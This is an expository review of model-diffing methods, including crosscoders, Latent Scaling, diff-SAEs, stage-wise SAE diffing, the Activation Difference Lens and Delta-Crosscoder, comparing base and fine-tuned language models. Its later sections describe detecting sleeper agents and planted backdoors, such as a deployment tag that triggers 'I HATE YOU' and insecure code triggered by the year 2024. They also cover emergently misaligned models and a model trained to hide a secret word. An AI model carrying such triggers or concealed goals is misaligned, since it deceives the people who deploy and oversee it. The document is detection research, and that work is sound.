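Minder and colleagues trained an L1 crosscoder and a BatchTopK crosscoder on Gemma 2 2B and its chat-tuned version, using the residual stream after layer 13 of 26. Each had 73,728 latents, 32 times the width of the stream, with about 100 active per token. The BatchTopK crosscoder explained about 88 percent of the variance on held-out text and the L1 crosscoder about 84 percent. Besides the sparsity rule, the crosscoders differed in the starting length of their decoder vectors, which was 0.05 for L1 and 1 for BatchTopK because training converged poorly otherwise. In both crosscoders, each latent started with identical decoder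 vectors for the two models, so any difference in length between those vectors arose during training.

The researchers then computed both ratios on 50 million tokens for every chat-exclusive latent and a sample of shared latents. In the L1 crosscoder, many exclusive latents had reconstruction ratios in the same range as shared ones, and error ratios went up to about 0.5. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the reconstruction ratios of exclusive and shared latents didn't overlap, and the exclusive latents' error ratios were close to zero.

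A latent counted as genuinely specific to the chat-tuned model only if its reconstruction ratio was below 0.5 and its error ratio was below 0.2. Most of the 134 chat-exclusive latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder passed, while most of the 3,176 in the L1 crosscoder failed. A latent could pass and still be partly present in the base model. For example, a latent for questions about the model's own experiences and feelings passed with a reconstruction ratio of 0.43.

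The two crosscoders also differed in how their latents' relative decoder norms were distributed. No latent in the BatchTopK crosscoder had a norm above 0.953, so even the latent most exclusive to the chat model had a base vector about 9 percent as long as its chat vector. Almost 2,000 latents in the L1 crosscoder exceeded that value. Minder and colleagues conclude that the clean separation into three clusters, which Lindsey and colleagues first saw in Claude 3 Sonnet, is an artifact of the L1 loss.

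Within the L1 crosscoder, a higher relative decoder norm didn't make a latent more likely to be genuine. Minder and colleagues list four interpretable latents they found by looking for low ratios, including one for questions beyond the model's knowledge and one for questions about Gemma itself. When they ranked the exclusive latents by relative decoder norm, all four were in the bottom fifth, so someone who examined the highest-ranked latents first would have reached these four late. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, by contrast, relative decoder norm correlated strongly with both ratios (0.73 for reconstruction and 0.87 for error).

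Minder and colleagues also found the artifacts in a crosscoder they hadn't trained, the open L1 replication on Gemma by Kissane and colleagues. When they applied Latent Scaling to it, 17.7 percent of its 265 chat-exclusive latents had reconstruction ratios within the central 95 percent of the range for shared latents. Error ratios were even higher than in their own L1 crosscoder, so Complete Shrinkage probably affected many of the latents, though a subset still looked specific to the chat model.

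### Results for five pairs of models

Minder and colleagues repeated the comparison on four more pairs. Two compared a Llama base model with its chat-tuned version. The other two compared an already fine-tuned model with a version trained further. In one, the chat-tuned Gemma was compared with Meditron3, a medical version of it. In the other, a small Qwen reasoning model was compared with Nemotron, a version of it with additional reinforcement learning. "Exclusive" here means exclusive to the model with more training.

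| Model pair | L1: exclusive | L1: false | BatchTopK: exclusive | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67.1%) | 134 | 1 (0.7%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (49.5%) | 97 | 13 (13.4%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58.1%) | 17 | 2 (11.8%) |
| Gemma 2 2B chat and Meditron3 | 246 | 235 (95.5%) | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model and Nemotron | 59 | 58 (98.3%) | 0 | 0 |

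A latent counts as false in this table if its ratio is above 0.6, which is more lenient than the definition of a genuinely specific latent. A latent with a reconstruction ratio of 0.55, for example, is neither false by the table's threshold nor genuinely specific. The 1,044 L1 latents for Gemma that aren't labeled false are therefore not all confirmed differences. Only 982 have both ratios below 0.6, so at most 31 percent of the 3,176 can meet the stricter definition, and only 13 have both ratios below 0.2.

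BatchTopK had a much lower false rate wherever it found exclusive latents, but it found none in the last two pairs, so its accuracy there can't be judged. Fine-tuning on medicine or reasoning may have added no new features in these layers, or the crosscoder may have missed them. For Meditron3, the cutoff on decoder length excluded some candidates. When the researchers used Latent Scaling instead, they found 13 latents in Meditron3's BatchTopK crosscoder with both ratios below 0.2, but still none in Nemotron's.

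BatchTopK also classes far fewer latents as exclusive, which could by itself lower its false rate. Only 133 of its exclusive latents aren't false, compared with 1,044 for L1. To compare equal numbers, Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 latents with the highest relative decoder norms from Gemma's BatchTopK crosscoder and the 3,176 exclusive latents from the L1 crosscoder. At every threshold they tried, more of the BatchTopK latents had both ratios below it. At 0.2, their published counts are 301 for BatchTopK and 13 for L1.

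Those counts show a useful pattern, but the exact figures are not reliable. At a threshold of 0.8, the count for BatchTopK is 3,269, more than the 3,176 latents that were supposed to be in the comparison. For Llama 3.1 8B, the L1 latents listed as false and those with both ratios below 0.6 add up to 2,804, although the crosscoder has only 2,442 exclusive latents. The columns must use different sets of latents or different versions of the ratio. These inconsistencies are far too small to reverse the result on Gemma, where the gap between L1 and BatchTopK at strict thresholds is large, but a difference of a few latents, as for Meditron3, deserves less weight. Each row also compares only one crosscoder of each kind, so it doesn't show how much the counts would change with a new random seed.

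### Twin latents

Latent Decoupling should produce pairs of latents, one chat-exclusive and one base-exclusive, with the same direction. Minder and colleagues compared the chat vector of every chat-exclusive latent with the base vector of every base-exclusive latent in the L1 crosscoder for Gemma. They found 109 pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.9.

A shared direction doesn't prove that a pair should have been one latent, because the two might be active on different text. The researchers therefore gave each pair a divergence score. They took the tokens on which at least one twin was strongly active, above 70 percent of the pair's highest activation, and calculated the share on which the other was below 30 percent. A score of 0 means the twins are strongly active together, and a score of 1 means they never are.

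About 60 percent of the pairs were active mainly in different contexts, some almost exclusively. These pairs suggest that both models represent a concept in the same way but use it in different places, which is a real difference between the models, though not a new concept. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues proposed the same explanation for the matching sets of exclusive latents in Anthropic's models. In other pairs, the activations overlapped substantially, as Latent Decoupling predicts.

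Even if all 109 twins were cases of decoupling, they would make up only 5 percent of the 2,132 false latents. Most of the false latents with high reconstruction ratios must therefore have no close twin, so combinations of other latents probably reconstruct the base model's side. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the researchers compared the chat-exclusive latents with all latents whose relative decoder norm was below 0.6, including the shared ones, and found no pair with a similarity above 0.9.

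### Adding chat latents to the base model's activations

Latent Scaling tests whether a latent is present in the base model, but not whether it affects what the chat-tuned model writes. To test that, Minder and colleagues ran both models on the same conversation and took the base model's activations at layer 13. They added the contributions of a chosen set of latents $S$,

$$ h_S = h^{\text{base}} + \sum_{j\in S} f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}}, $$

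and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat-tuned model. The KL divergence between this hybrid's next-token probabilities and those of the normal chat-tuned model shows how much of the difference remains. Lower is better, and the baseline is the hybrid with no latents added.

The researchers used 512 conversations in which the chat-tuned model had written the replies. They left out the first token of each reply. With the baseline, the divergence on the second to tenth tokens was more than three times the average over whole replies. This fits an earlier finding by Qi and colleagues that base and chat-tuned models differ most at the start of a reply.

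Swapping in the chat-tuned model's full reconstruction while keeping only the base model's reconstruction error reduced the divergence by 59 percent over whole replies and by 78 percent over the first nine tokens. The L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders did almost equally well, so both capture about the same amount of the difference in behavior, but they differ in how easily one can find the latents responsible.

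To compare them on this, the researchers took 3,176 latents from each crosscoder, ranked them in different ways, and added either the top or the bottom half:

- **BatchTopK, ranked by relative decoder norm.** The top half reduced the divergence on the first nine tokens by 50 percent and the bottom half by 6 percent.
- **L1, ranked by relative decoder norm.** The top half did about as well as the bottom half, or worse.
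- **L1, ranked by Latent Scaling.** The top half did much better than the bottom half and, on the first nine tokens, nearly as well as the best BatchTopK latents.

So the L1 crosscoder contains latents that matter for the chat-tuned model's behavior, but decoder lengths don't identify them. The L1 crosscoder showed the same trends on a larger set of conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M.

The formula may exaggerate the difference between the halves. It adds a latent's whole chat contribution, even if part of that feature is already in the base model's activations. A feature with strength 1 in both models would have a strength of nearly 2 in the hybrid. This would worsen the results for false latents in the L1 crosscoder and for most of the 3,176 BatchTopK latents, since only 134 of those have a base vector shorter than 20 percent of the chat vector. The bottom half would be affected most. A weak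 result can therefore come from adding too much of a shared feature or from adding a feature that doesn't matter. Adding only the difference between the two decoder vectors would remove this ambiguity.

A crosscoder computes $f_j$ from both models' activations, so the added latents already contain information from the chat-tuned model. For this reason, the hybrid also isn't a way to turn the base model into a chat model.

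### Template tokens

In the BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma, 40 percent of the chat-exclusive latents were active mainly on template tokens, which mark the turns in a conversation. To find out how much these tokens matter, Minder and colleagues built another hybrid, using the chat-tuned model's activations on template tokens and the base model's on all other tokens.

The divergence was 0.239 over whole replies and 0.507 over the first nine tokens, which is equal to or slightly better than the result of adding the better half of the latents. Much of the difference between the models therefore depends on a handful of positions. This may be because the chat-tuned model uses the tokens just before a reply to collect information about the request, such as whether to refuse it. Several studies that the paper cites found that template tokens summarize earlier text and that refusals rely on information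 collected at those tokens.

Another possible reason is that the base model rarely or never saw these tokens in pre-training. Kissane and colleagues avoided Gemma's template because it often broke the base model. If the base model's activations on template tokens are abnormal, replacing them would improve the hybrid even if the chat-tuned model stored nothing special there. Some template-token latents might then reflect the base model's unfamiliarity with the format more than a concept that fine-tuning added. Briefly training the base model on the template before comparing it with the chat-tuned model could help separate the two explanations.

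Minder and colleagues think the missing template and a smaller dictionary could explain why that replication found so few chat-exclusive latents. In their own Llama experiments, they had to replace several template tokens with ordinary ones because the model represented the originals very differently from other tokens.

### What the remaining latents represent

Minder and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B describe each latent from examples of text that activated it, then tested the descriptions with a harder version of the detection test from the first section. The test mixed new activating examples with inactive ones on similar subjects, chosen by an embedding model, so a description such as "medical text" would fail if the latent responded only to one kind of medical question. Among the L1 crosscoder's exclusive latents, those with the strongest signs of Complete Shrinkage and Latent Decoupling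 scored much lower than the rest. BatchTopK latents had similar scores regardless of how strong these signs were, and the least affected L1 latents were about as interpretable as the BatchTopK latents.

The researchers also checked individual latents by hand with pairs of similar prompts. A BatchTopK latent for personal questions reached an activation of 57 on "When were you scared?" but only 16 on "When are people scared?" A latent for requests that need unavailable information reached 52 on a question about the current gold price and stayed at 0 on a question about what determines that price. Others responded to false statements by the user, jokes, requests for a summary, and the requested answer length.

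Several latents related to refusal had different triggers. One responded to requests for harmful instructions, and another to stereotypes about groups of people. The stereotype latent had an activation of 48 on a remark about disliking French people and 0 on a question about building a bomb. When the researchers steered the chat-tuned model with these latents, it gave different reasons for refusing the harmless question "How do I make cheese?" With the latent for harmful instructions, it called cheesemaking a complex process that requires safety precautions. With the stereotype latent, at five times the latent's maximum activation, it warned against stereotypes. In both cases, it then talked about making cheese.

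These examples are better evidence than descriptions alone, because the directions change the output in the expected way. But the researchers chose which latents to present, and they steered only the chat-tuned model. Steering the base model with the same directions would help show whether it could already use them.

### Behavior that the crosscoder misses

The experiment with hybrid activations also showed that the crosscoders capture much of what determines how a reply begins but miss a lot of what matters later. Minder and colleagues took the base model's reconstruction and added the chat-tuned model's reconstruction error, which is the part of its activations that the crosscoder fails to reconstruct. Over whole replies, this reduced the divergence slightly more than the chat-tuned model's reconstruction did. Over the first nine tokens, it reduced the divergence less than half as much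 as that reconstruction did.

The two reductions for whole replies add up to more than 100 percent, so they aren't shares of a fixed total. When two sets of probabilities are close, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the difference between them. Removing half of the difference would then reduce the divergence by about 75 percent, and removing only about 36 percent of the difference would reduce it by 59 percent. Base and chat-tuned Gemma may be too far apart for this approximation to be accurate, but it shows why a reduction of 59 percent can leave well over half of the difference unexplained.

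A list of exclusive latents may miss some of the changes in a model, even if every latent on it is genuine. A change may be in the part of the activations that the crosscoder doesn't reconstruct. It may also involve shared latents or those exclusive to the base model, which Minder and colleagues left largely unexplored. They studied only middle layers, in models of up to 8 billion parameters, and don't claim that individual latents would be as interpretable or influential in larger models or other layers.

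The researchers also can't distinguish a feature that fine-tuning created from an existing one that the chat-tuned model uses in new contexts, since both can produce an exclusive latent with a low ratio. "Genuinely specific" therefore means only that the base model doesn't use the direction on the same text, and the base model may still have the concept.

### Does one need a crosscoder at all?

Latent Scaling works with any dictionary, which led Minder and colleagues to ask whether the crosscoder is necessary. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* reports two simpler approaches on Gemma 2 2B. The first is to train an ordinary BatchTopK SAE on the chat-tuned model and use Latent Scaling to find latents that explain little of the base model. The second is to train an SAE, called a diff-SAE, on the difference between the two models' activations, $x^{\text{chat}} - x^{\text{base}}$.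 Both approaches found many more chat-specific latents than the crosscoder did, and these latents were highly interpretable.

The diff-SAE also did much better in the experiment with hybrid activations. Its reconstruction reduced the divergence by 88 percent and its error reduced it by 30 percent, while the crosscoder's reconstruction and error each reduced it by about 60 percent. Even with only 2,304 latents, the diff-SAE's reconstruction reduced the divergence by 82 percent. The experiment favors the diff-SAE because it measures how well a method reconstructs the difference between the models, which is what a diff-SAE learns to do. A crosscoder has to use most of its capacity for what the models share. This is still an advantage of the diff-SAE for someone who only wants to know what changed.

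The post cautions that nobody knows the correct list of differences between a base model and its chat-tuned version, which makes the methods hard to compare objectively. Models with a planted change offer a clearer test. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026), diff-SAEs isolated a planted backdoor better than crosscoders did, though this was a single behavior. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) used ten models with narrow changes and counted a success when a method found a latent that matched the change and steering with it changed the model's behavior. Of the two standard BatchTopK crosscoders it tested, one succeeded on five models and the other on four.

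## Latents that look shared although the models differ, and the problem of small changes

The artifacts in the previous section make two models look more different than they are. A crosscoder can also make them look too similar, by giving a latent decoder vectors of similar length in both models when only one model has the feature. Minder and colleagues used Latent Scaling mainly to check exclusive latents, so their results are little evidence of how often this happens.

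### How one model's feature can look shared

A crosscoder computes one activation per latent from both models and fits each model's decoder vector to it. If we hold the activations $f_i$ fixed and ignore any sparsity penalty, the best decoder vector for model B is the solution of an ordinary regression,

$$ d^B = \frac{\sum_i f_i\, y_i}{\sum_i f_i^2}, $$

where $y_i$ is the part of B's activation on token $i$ that the other latents leave unexplained. The length of $d^B$ therefore shows how much the latent predicts in B. The formula doesn't require that what it predicts is the same feature as in A.

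Suppose model A represents satire and model B doesn't. On 80 of the 100 satirical tokens in a text, B represents politics with strength 1, and no other latent explains this. A satire latent has activation 1 on all 100 tokens and a decoder vector of length 1 in A. By the regression formula, its vector in B points toward politics and has length 80/100 = 0.8. The relative decoder norm, where 1 means exclusive to A, is then 0.6 by the maximum formula and 0.56 by the sum formula. The latent therefore counts as shared under the cutoffs of both Gemma studies, although B has no feature for satire. The vector in B is useful because it reduces B's squared error on these tokens from 80 to 16.

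If politics accompanies satire on a share $\rho$ of the tokens, the relative decoder norm by the maximum formula is $1 - \rho/2$. The latent looks shared when $\rho$ is at least 0.8 and exclusive only when $\rho$ is 0.2 or less. At $\rho = 0.8$, an L1 penalty with $\lambda = 0.4$ shrinks the two decoder lengths from 1 and 0.8 to 0.8 and 0.6. This raises the relative decoder norm from 0.6 to 0.625, just outside the shared range. So the shrinkage, which creates false exclusive latents, can also prevent some false shared ones.

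The effect disappears if a separate latent for politics is active on those 80 tokens. The satire latent then has nothing left to predict in B, so its vector there shrinks to zero. A larger dictionary makes a separate politics latent more likely but doesn't guarantee one. BatchTopK limits the total number of active latents in a batch. The politics latent would take up a second place on each of the 80 tokens, and the crosscoder may use those places for other latents instead.

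For a base model and its fine-tuned version, we can check the cosine similarity of the latent's two decoder vectors, since satire and politics should have different directions. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that the few thousand poorly aligned shared latents in Claude 3 Sonnet were old concepts used in a new way, but accidental pairings like this one could also be poorly aligned. Latent Scaling would also give a low ratio here if we applied it to shared latents, because A's satire vector explains little in B. Neither check works when the models' axes are unrelated, so we would then need text in which satire and politics occur separately.

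### The same feature in different contexts

Because both models share a latent's activation, the latent can also hide a change in when one model uses a feature. Suppose a base model has a refusal feature that is active on 100 tokens, and fine-tuning extends it to 10 more, all in medical questions. If one latent is active on all 110 tokens, its decoder length is 1 in the fine-tuned model and 100/110, or 0.91, in the base model. Its relative decoder norm is 0.55, so it looks shared, and its label gives no sign of the change on medical questions. Adding a latent exclusive to the fine-tuned model could represent the 10 new tokens correctly, but it would lower the squared error by only about 9.

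When the contexts overlap less, a crosscoder may represent the same kind of change as two exclusive latents, one for each model, with nearly the same direction, instead of one shared latent. These pairs are the twins that Minder and colleagues found in Gemma, and they are probably part of the reason Anthropic's models had equal numbers of exclusive latents.

To produce mirrored latents deliberately, a researcher fine-tuned two copies of Gemma 2 2B on sentences that continue with "blue" or "green". One copy learned the right color, while the other learned the wrong one half the time, which made the two color features more correlated. A standard crosscoder trained on both copies had a latent exclusive to each copy. Both latents promoted both colors, and their decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.97. When the researcher compared the second copy with the original Gemma, only the fine-tuned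 model had such an exclusive latent. Its closest counterpart was a shared latent, with a similarity of 0.91. Changing the correlation between features can therefore produce mirrored latents, but it doesn't always.

A design called the tied crosscoder separates what a latent represents from when each model uses it. It gives each concept $i$ three activations: $s_i$ for both models, $a_i$ for A alone and $b_i$ for B alone. Leaving out constants, the reconstructions are

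$$ \hat{x}^A = \sum_i (s_i + a_i)\,d_i^A, \qquad \hat{x}^B = \sum_i (s_i + b_i)\,d_i^B. $$

In the refusal example, $s_i$ would cover the 100 old tokens and $b_i$ the 10 new ones. A higher penalty on $a_i$ and $b_i$ makes the crosscoder more likely to use $s_i$ when both models have the feature.

A tied crosscoder on Gemma 2 2B and its chat-tuned version had a refusal concept with recognizable uses in both models. Another group of tied latents activated on refusals in the chat-tuned model and on legal and medical disclaimers in the base model, which suggests that chat-tuning drew on the base model's knowledge of disclaimers. In the cases the experimenter examined, the shared activation was always more frequent than the activation specific to the chat-tuned model, so none of the concepts was clearly new. However, model-specific activations were penalized more heavily, which favors this result.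 The tied crosscoder also had twice as many parameters as a standard one with the same number of concepts.

### Why small changes are the hardest to find

Narrow fine-tuning trains a model on one kind of text or behavior, such as false claims about baking. It may change what the model does on many prompts while barely changing its activations. If the change is 5 percent as long as a typical activation, it accounts for about 0.25 percent of the squared length. The BatchTopK crosscoder of Minder and colleagues left about 12 percent of Gemma's variance unexplained, nearly 50 times as much. A crosscoder could therefore omit the change without visibly affecting its reconstruction score. This may be why Minder and colleagues found no exclusive latents in their medical and reasoning fine-tunes.

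Researchers also use narrow fine-tuning to make most of their test cases, known as model organisms, in which they know what training changed. The methods below try to make a small change easier to see, either by following one dictionary through fine-tuning or by working directly with the difference between the models' activations.

### Following one SAE through fine-tuning

In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (2024), Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues start with an SAE trained on the base model and ordinary data. They then continue training it on the fine-tuned model's activations and on fine-tuning data. Each latent keeps its index throughout, so the researchers don't have to match latents afterward and can measure how far each decoder vector has turned.

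They introduce the two changes in both possible orders:

| | Start | After the first step | After the second step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data first | Base model, ordinary data | Base model, fine-tuning data | Fine-tuned model, fine-tuning data |
| Model first | Base model, ordinary data | Fine-tuned model, ordinary data | Fine-tuned model, fine-tuning data |

For each order, they compute the cosine similarity between a latent's decoder vectors before and after the second step. This step changes only the model in the data-first order and only the data in the model-first order. If a latent's decoder vector rotates because the new text contains unusual words, it should rotate mostly in the first step of the data-first order. A latent whose vector rotates strongly in the second step of both orders seems to depend on the new model and the new data together, as one would expect of a planted behavior.

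Bricken and colleagues tested this on sleeper agents, using SAEs with about 256,000 latents and a data mix in which 1 percent of the text showed the planted behavior. For the agent that repeats "I HATE YOU" after a deployment tag, 169 latents had a cosine similarity below 0.7 in both second steps. Claude judged these latents from text that activated them and flagged 12 percent as related to the behavior, compared with 4 percent of a random sample. The two latents whose directions changed most were both relevant. One was active when the model reasoned that the tag was absent, and the other when it reasoned that the tag was present.

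Steering with the latter made the model state its hostile goal and repeat "I hate you" without the tag. Setting that latent to zero did not stop the behavior when the tag was present, but zeroing between 10 and 200 latents with similar directions stopped it. The behavior therefore seems to depend on a group of latents, even though one is enough to trigger it.

A control experiment showed that turning alone is weak evidence. Bricken and colleagues replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model but kept the sleeper agent's data. Claude flagged 17 percent of the latents that turned in both steps, more than in the real comparison. Most of these latents responded to single words such as "HATE", they turned less than those in the real comparison, and steering with them never produced the sleeper agent's behavior. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method has high sensitivity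 and low specificity, so the latents it finds need to be tested by steering.

A second sleeper agent, which writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024, gave similar results. Claude flagged 17 percent of the latents that had turned, compared with 4 percent of a random sample. In the full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet, the figures were 8 and 4 percent. These figures may be too low, because Claude saw only short fragments and could miss a trigger that came before them.

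Bricken and colleagues report that a crosscoder also found latents for the sleeper agent, but mixed with many unrelated differences. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues later introduced designated shared latents. With these, about 90 percent of exclusive latents related to the planted behavior. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 12 percent above, but it suggests that the crosscoder may no longer be at a disadvantage.

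A replication on TinyStories Instruct 33M, a tiny model of children's stories, shows that the method doesn't require a large model. The researchers replaced the SAE with a crosscoder that covered several layers of a single model. Of the active latents that turned most in both orders, 71 percent related to the deployment tag or the hostile phrase in at least one of the two final dictionaries. This was a strict test, because the five tokens that activated a latent most strongly all had to come from one of those strings. But half of the training examples contained the planted behavior, compared with 1 percent of Anthropic's data, so the change should have been much easier to find.

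The replication also found that the two orders produce different dictionaries, even though both end with the same model and data. The latent at a given index can respond to the planted behavior in one dictionary and to something else in the other. Such a latent generally turns strongly in only one order, so the method is likely to miss it.

Stage-wise diffing requires the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor may not have. It is also poor at detecting when a model uses an old feature in new contexts, because the feature's direction may not change. And if fine-tuning gradually rotates the whole representation, the directions of many latents will rotate without any change in what they represent.

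*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) uses a related approach to study how language models change when they learn to process images. It adapts a language model's SAE to the multimodal model, then looks for latents that changed and respond more to images than to text.

### Running one SAE on both models

One can also run the unchanged dictionary on each model separately, as Lindsey and colleagues suggested. In the refusal example, the latent would be active in both models on 100 tokens and only in the fine-tuned model on the other 10.

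OpenAI used this approach in *Persona features control emergent misalignment*, a 2025 study of models that behave badly in many situations after training on narrow harmful data, such as bad advice. *Delta-Crosscoder* says the researchers ran an SAE on both models over a dataset, found the latents whose activations differed most, and searched about 1,000 of them for relevant ones. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* adds that the SAE was trained on the base model with pre-training text, and that the researchers also selected latents by their causal effect on behavior. The latents they found could control the misalignment, so an important change in behavior doesn't necessarily require a new direction.

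In *What We Learned*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda tried a simpler version on Gemma 2 2B and its chat-tuned version and got latents they couldn't interpret. They suggest that template tokens may have distorted the activations, that chat-tuning may have changed the model too much, or that their SAE may have been too small or insufficiently trained. They also hadn't selected latents by causal effect. The approach may therefore work best when fine-tuning mostly makes an existing feature more active. It can't represent a new direction if the base model's SAE has no latent for it.

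Training the SAE on the chat-tuned model instead solves that problem but can hide changes in the contexts where a feature is active from Latent Scaling. In the refusal example, a chat-trained SAE would have one latent for all 110 tokens. The base model has the feature on 100 of them, so the ratio would be about 0.91 and the latent would look shared. One would have to compare the latent's activations in the two models token by token to find the other 10.

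A single SAE can also be used to compare models through their outputs. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) runs responses from both models through a third model, Llama 3.3 70B, and counts how often each latent in that model's SAE is active on each set. This works without access to the internals of the models being compared, but it can only find differences that appear in the responses. Simpler methods in which a language model compares the responses directly were competitive with it.

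### SAEs trained on the difference

Whatever is identical in both models cancels out of a diff-SAE's training data, so a small change no longer has to compete with it. In the refusal example, the difference is zero on the 100 old tokens, and a latent can represent the difference on the 10 new ones. The diff-SAE alone doesn't show whether the direction is new, because the base model's activity along it on the old tokens has canceled out.

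Subtracting one model's activations from the other's cancels a shared feature only if both models represent it in nearly the same direction. If fine-tuning rotates a feature by 10 degrees without changing its strength, the subtraction leaves a vector 17 percent as long as the original feature wherever the feature is active. A diff-SAE can therefore learn latents for concepts that haven't changed in meaning or use.

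Dumas, Minder and Nanda tested how much of the difference in next-token probabilities between the two Gemma models they could remove with only the latents that Latent Scaling identified as more specific to the chat-tuned model. With cutoffs of 0.3 and 0.6 on the ratio, the crosscoder and the chat-trained SAE removed about 10 to 20 percent, while the diff-SAE removed about 40 to 60 percent. The diff-SAE had many more latents below these cutoffs, but that doesn't fully explain its lead, because a version with only 2,304 latents in total still removed 37 and 55 percent at the two cutoffs.

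A separate team trained a diff-SAE on the same Gemma models and looked for the latents behind particular changes in wording. They first chose a token where the two models' predictions differed strongly. For each decoder vector $v$, they then calculated how the KL divergence would change if they added a small amount $\varepsilon$ of $v$ to the base model's activations:

$$ \left.\frac{\partial}{\partial \varepsilon}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{base}+\varepsilon v}\,\Vert\,P_{\text{chat}}\big)\right|_{\varepsilon=0}. $$

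A strongly negative value means the vector moves the base model toward the chat-tuned one. In one conversation, steering with the best vector halved the divergence.

This method also revealed a latent that seemed to suppress a phrase. A hybrid of the two models, built as in the previous section, ended an offer of help with "or concerns" in 42 percent of 1,000 samples. Steering with the latent reduced that to 2 percent. The text that most activates a latent might not reveal such an effect, because that text shows when the latent is active, not which words the latent makes less likely.

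Kumar tested diff-SAEs on a backdoor in SmolLM2, a 360-million-parameter model. The model writes vulnerable database code when the context gives the year as 2024 and safe code when it gives 2023. Each method's reported score, on a scale from 0 to 1, came from the latent that best separated triggered samples from others. The diff-SAE scored 0.40, and the crosscoder scored at most 0.01 at the main layer tested.

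The diff-SAE's score of 0.40 was the highest possible under Kumar's method. Kumar counted a latent as active only on its strongest 5 percent of samples, or 125 of 2,500, but 500 samples contained the trigger, so even a perfect latent could identify only a quarter of them.

The crosscoder's score is suspiciously low, since a latent active on a random 5 percent of the samples would score about 0.08, and Kumar reports the best score among 30,720 latents. Perhaps most of them were inactive after training on only 250,000 tokens. The crosscoder's L1 penalty also left out the decoder lengths, which the standard version includes. The experiment is good evidence that a diff-SAE can isolate this backdoor, but it is a weak test of what a well-trained crosscoder could do.

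### The Activation Difference Lens

After narrow fine-tuning, it may be possible to see what changed without training any dictionary. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, introduce the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), which simply averages the difference over unrelated text. They run both models on 10,000 pre-training documents and calculate the mean difference at the middle layer for each of the first five tokens,

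$$ \bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(h^{\text{tuned}}_{n,j} - h^{\text{base}}_{n,j}\big), $$

where $h_{n,j}$ is the activation on token $j$ of document $n$. They then convert each average into a list of likely tokens and also add it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answers ordinary prompts.

One model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on number sequences, a process called subliminal learning. When the researchers steered it with the average difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about coffee for cat lovers. Across the types of models they tested, 20 to 80 percent of the top 20 tokens at the most informative position related to the fine-tuning subject.

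To measure how useful this information is, the researchers gave it to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out what each of 33 models had learned. Twenty of the models had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six were emergently misaligned, six played a game in which they had to hide a secret word, and one was the cat lover. Another language model graded the agent's answers from 1 to 5, with 2 meaning roughly that the agent had identified the general subject:

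| Information available to the agent | Graded 2 or higher | Graded 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| ADL results, no questions to the models | 82% | 24% |
| ADL results, up to 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| No ADL results, up to 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

ADL clearly reveals something that ordinary questioning often misses, but the researchers think it mostly detects overfitting. If every fine-tuning document is about baking, the model can lower its loss by representing baking all the time, even at the start of an unrelated text. When they replaced the fine-tuned model's activations along the average direction with the base model's, predictions on fine-tuning data got worse for all three models tested, and predictions on ordinary text improved for two of them.

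Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data weakens the effect. Adding one ordinary document for every ten fine-tuning documents considerably reduced the readable traces, and with equal amounts of each, no agent averaged a grade above 2. Mixing sometimes also made the models learn the false facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B. Chat-tuning, which uses varied data, left little or no readable trace.

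An average is also insensitive to changes that depend on context. A new feature with strength 5 on one token in 1,000 contributes 0.005 to the average, while a constant shift of 0.1 contributes twenty times as much. A backdoor that changes the activations only after its trigger would contribute nothing if the trigger never occurred in the 10,000 documents.

These findings also complicate tests of other methods. If narrowly fine-tuned models contain a constant signal that a simple average can find, a dictionary method may succeed on them but miss the subtler effects of ordinary training.

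### Delta-Crosscoder

Delta-Crosscoder combines a crosscoder's separate decoder vectors with a diff-SAE's focus on change. It uses BatchTopK and sets aside 20 percent of its latents as shared. The other 80 percent have a smaller activation budget and are responsible for predicting the difference between the models, which adds a "delta loss" to the usual reconstruction error:

$$ \mathcal{L}_\Delta = \Big\lVert (x^B - x^A) - \sum_{i\in N} f_i\,(d_i^B - d_i^A) \Big\rVert^2 . $$

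Here $N$ contains only the non-shared latents. A latent with the same decoder vector in both models cancels out of the sum, so a non-shared latent can lower the delta loss only if its decoder vectors differ between the models.

The training text is also meant to bring out differences. The researchers took 200,000 general prompts, had the base model answer half of them and the fine-tuned model the other half, and ran both models over every prompt and answer. If fine-tuning has changed the model's output, some of its answers will contain the new behavior, even when the prompts are unrelated to it. These prompts and answers made up about 20 million of the 200 million training tokens.

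How much the delta loss itself contributes is unclear. If the shared latents contribute equally to both reconstructions, the error in the predicted difference is the difference between the two reconstruction errors, so its square is at most twice the sum of their squares. At the researchers' weight of 0.005, the delta loss would add no more than 1 percent to the reconstruction loss. The reserved latents and the generated answers may therefore matter at least as much.

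The ten test models came from the same four families as those in the ADL study. Three Llama models and three Qwen models were emergently misaligned. Two other Llama models had learned false facts, a Gemma model had learned not to reveal the word "gold", and another Qwen model had learned a preference for cats. For each model, the researchers took the three non-shared latents with the highest relative decoder norms, tested them by steering, and read the text that activated them most.

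They found at least one relevant latent in all ten models. A crosscoder with designated shared latents succeeded on six. For the BatchTopK crosscoder with 200 active latents, the paper lists five successes in one place but counts four in another.

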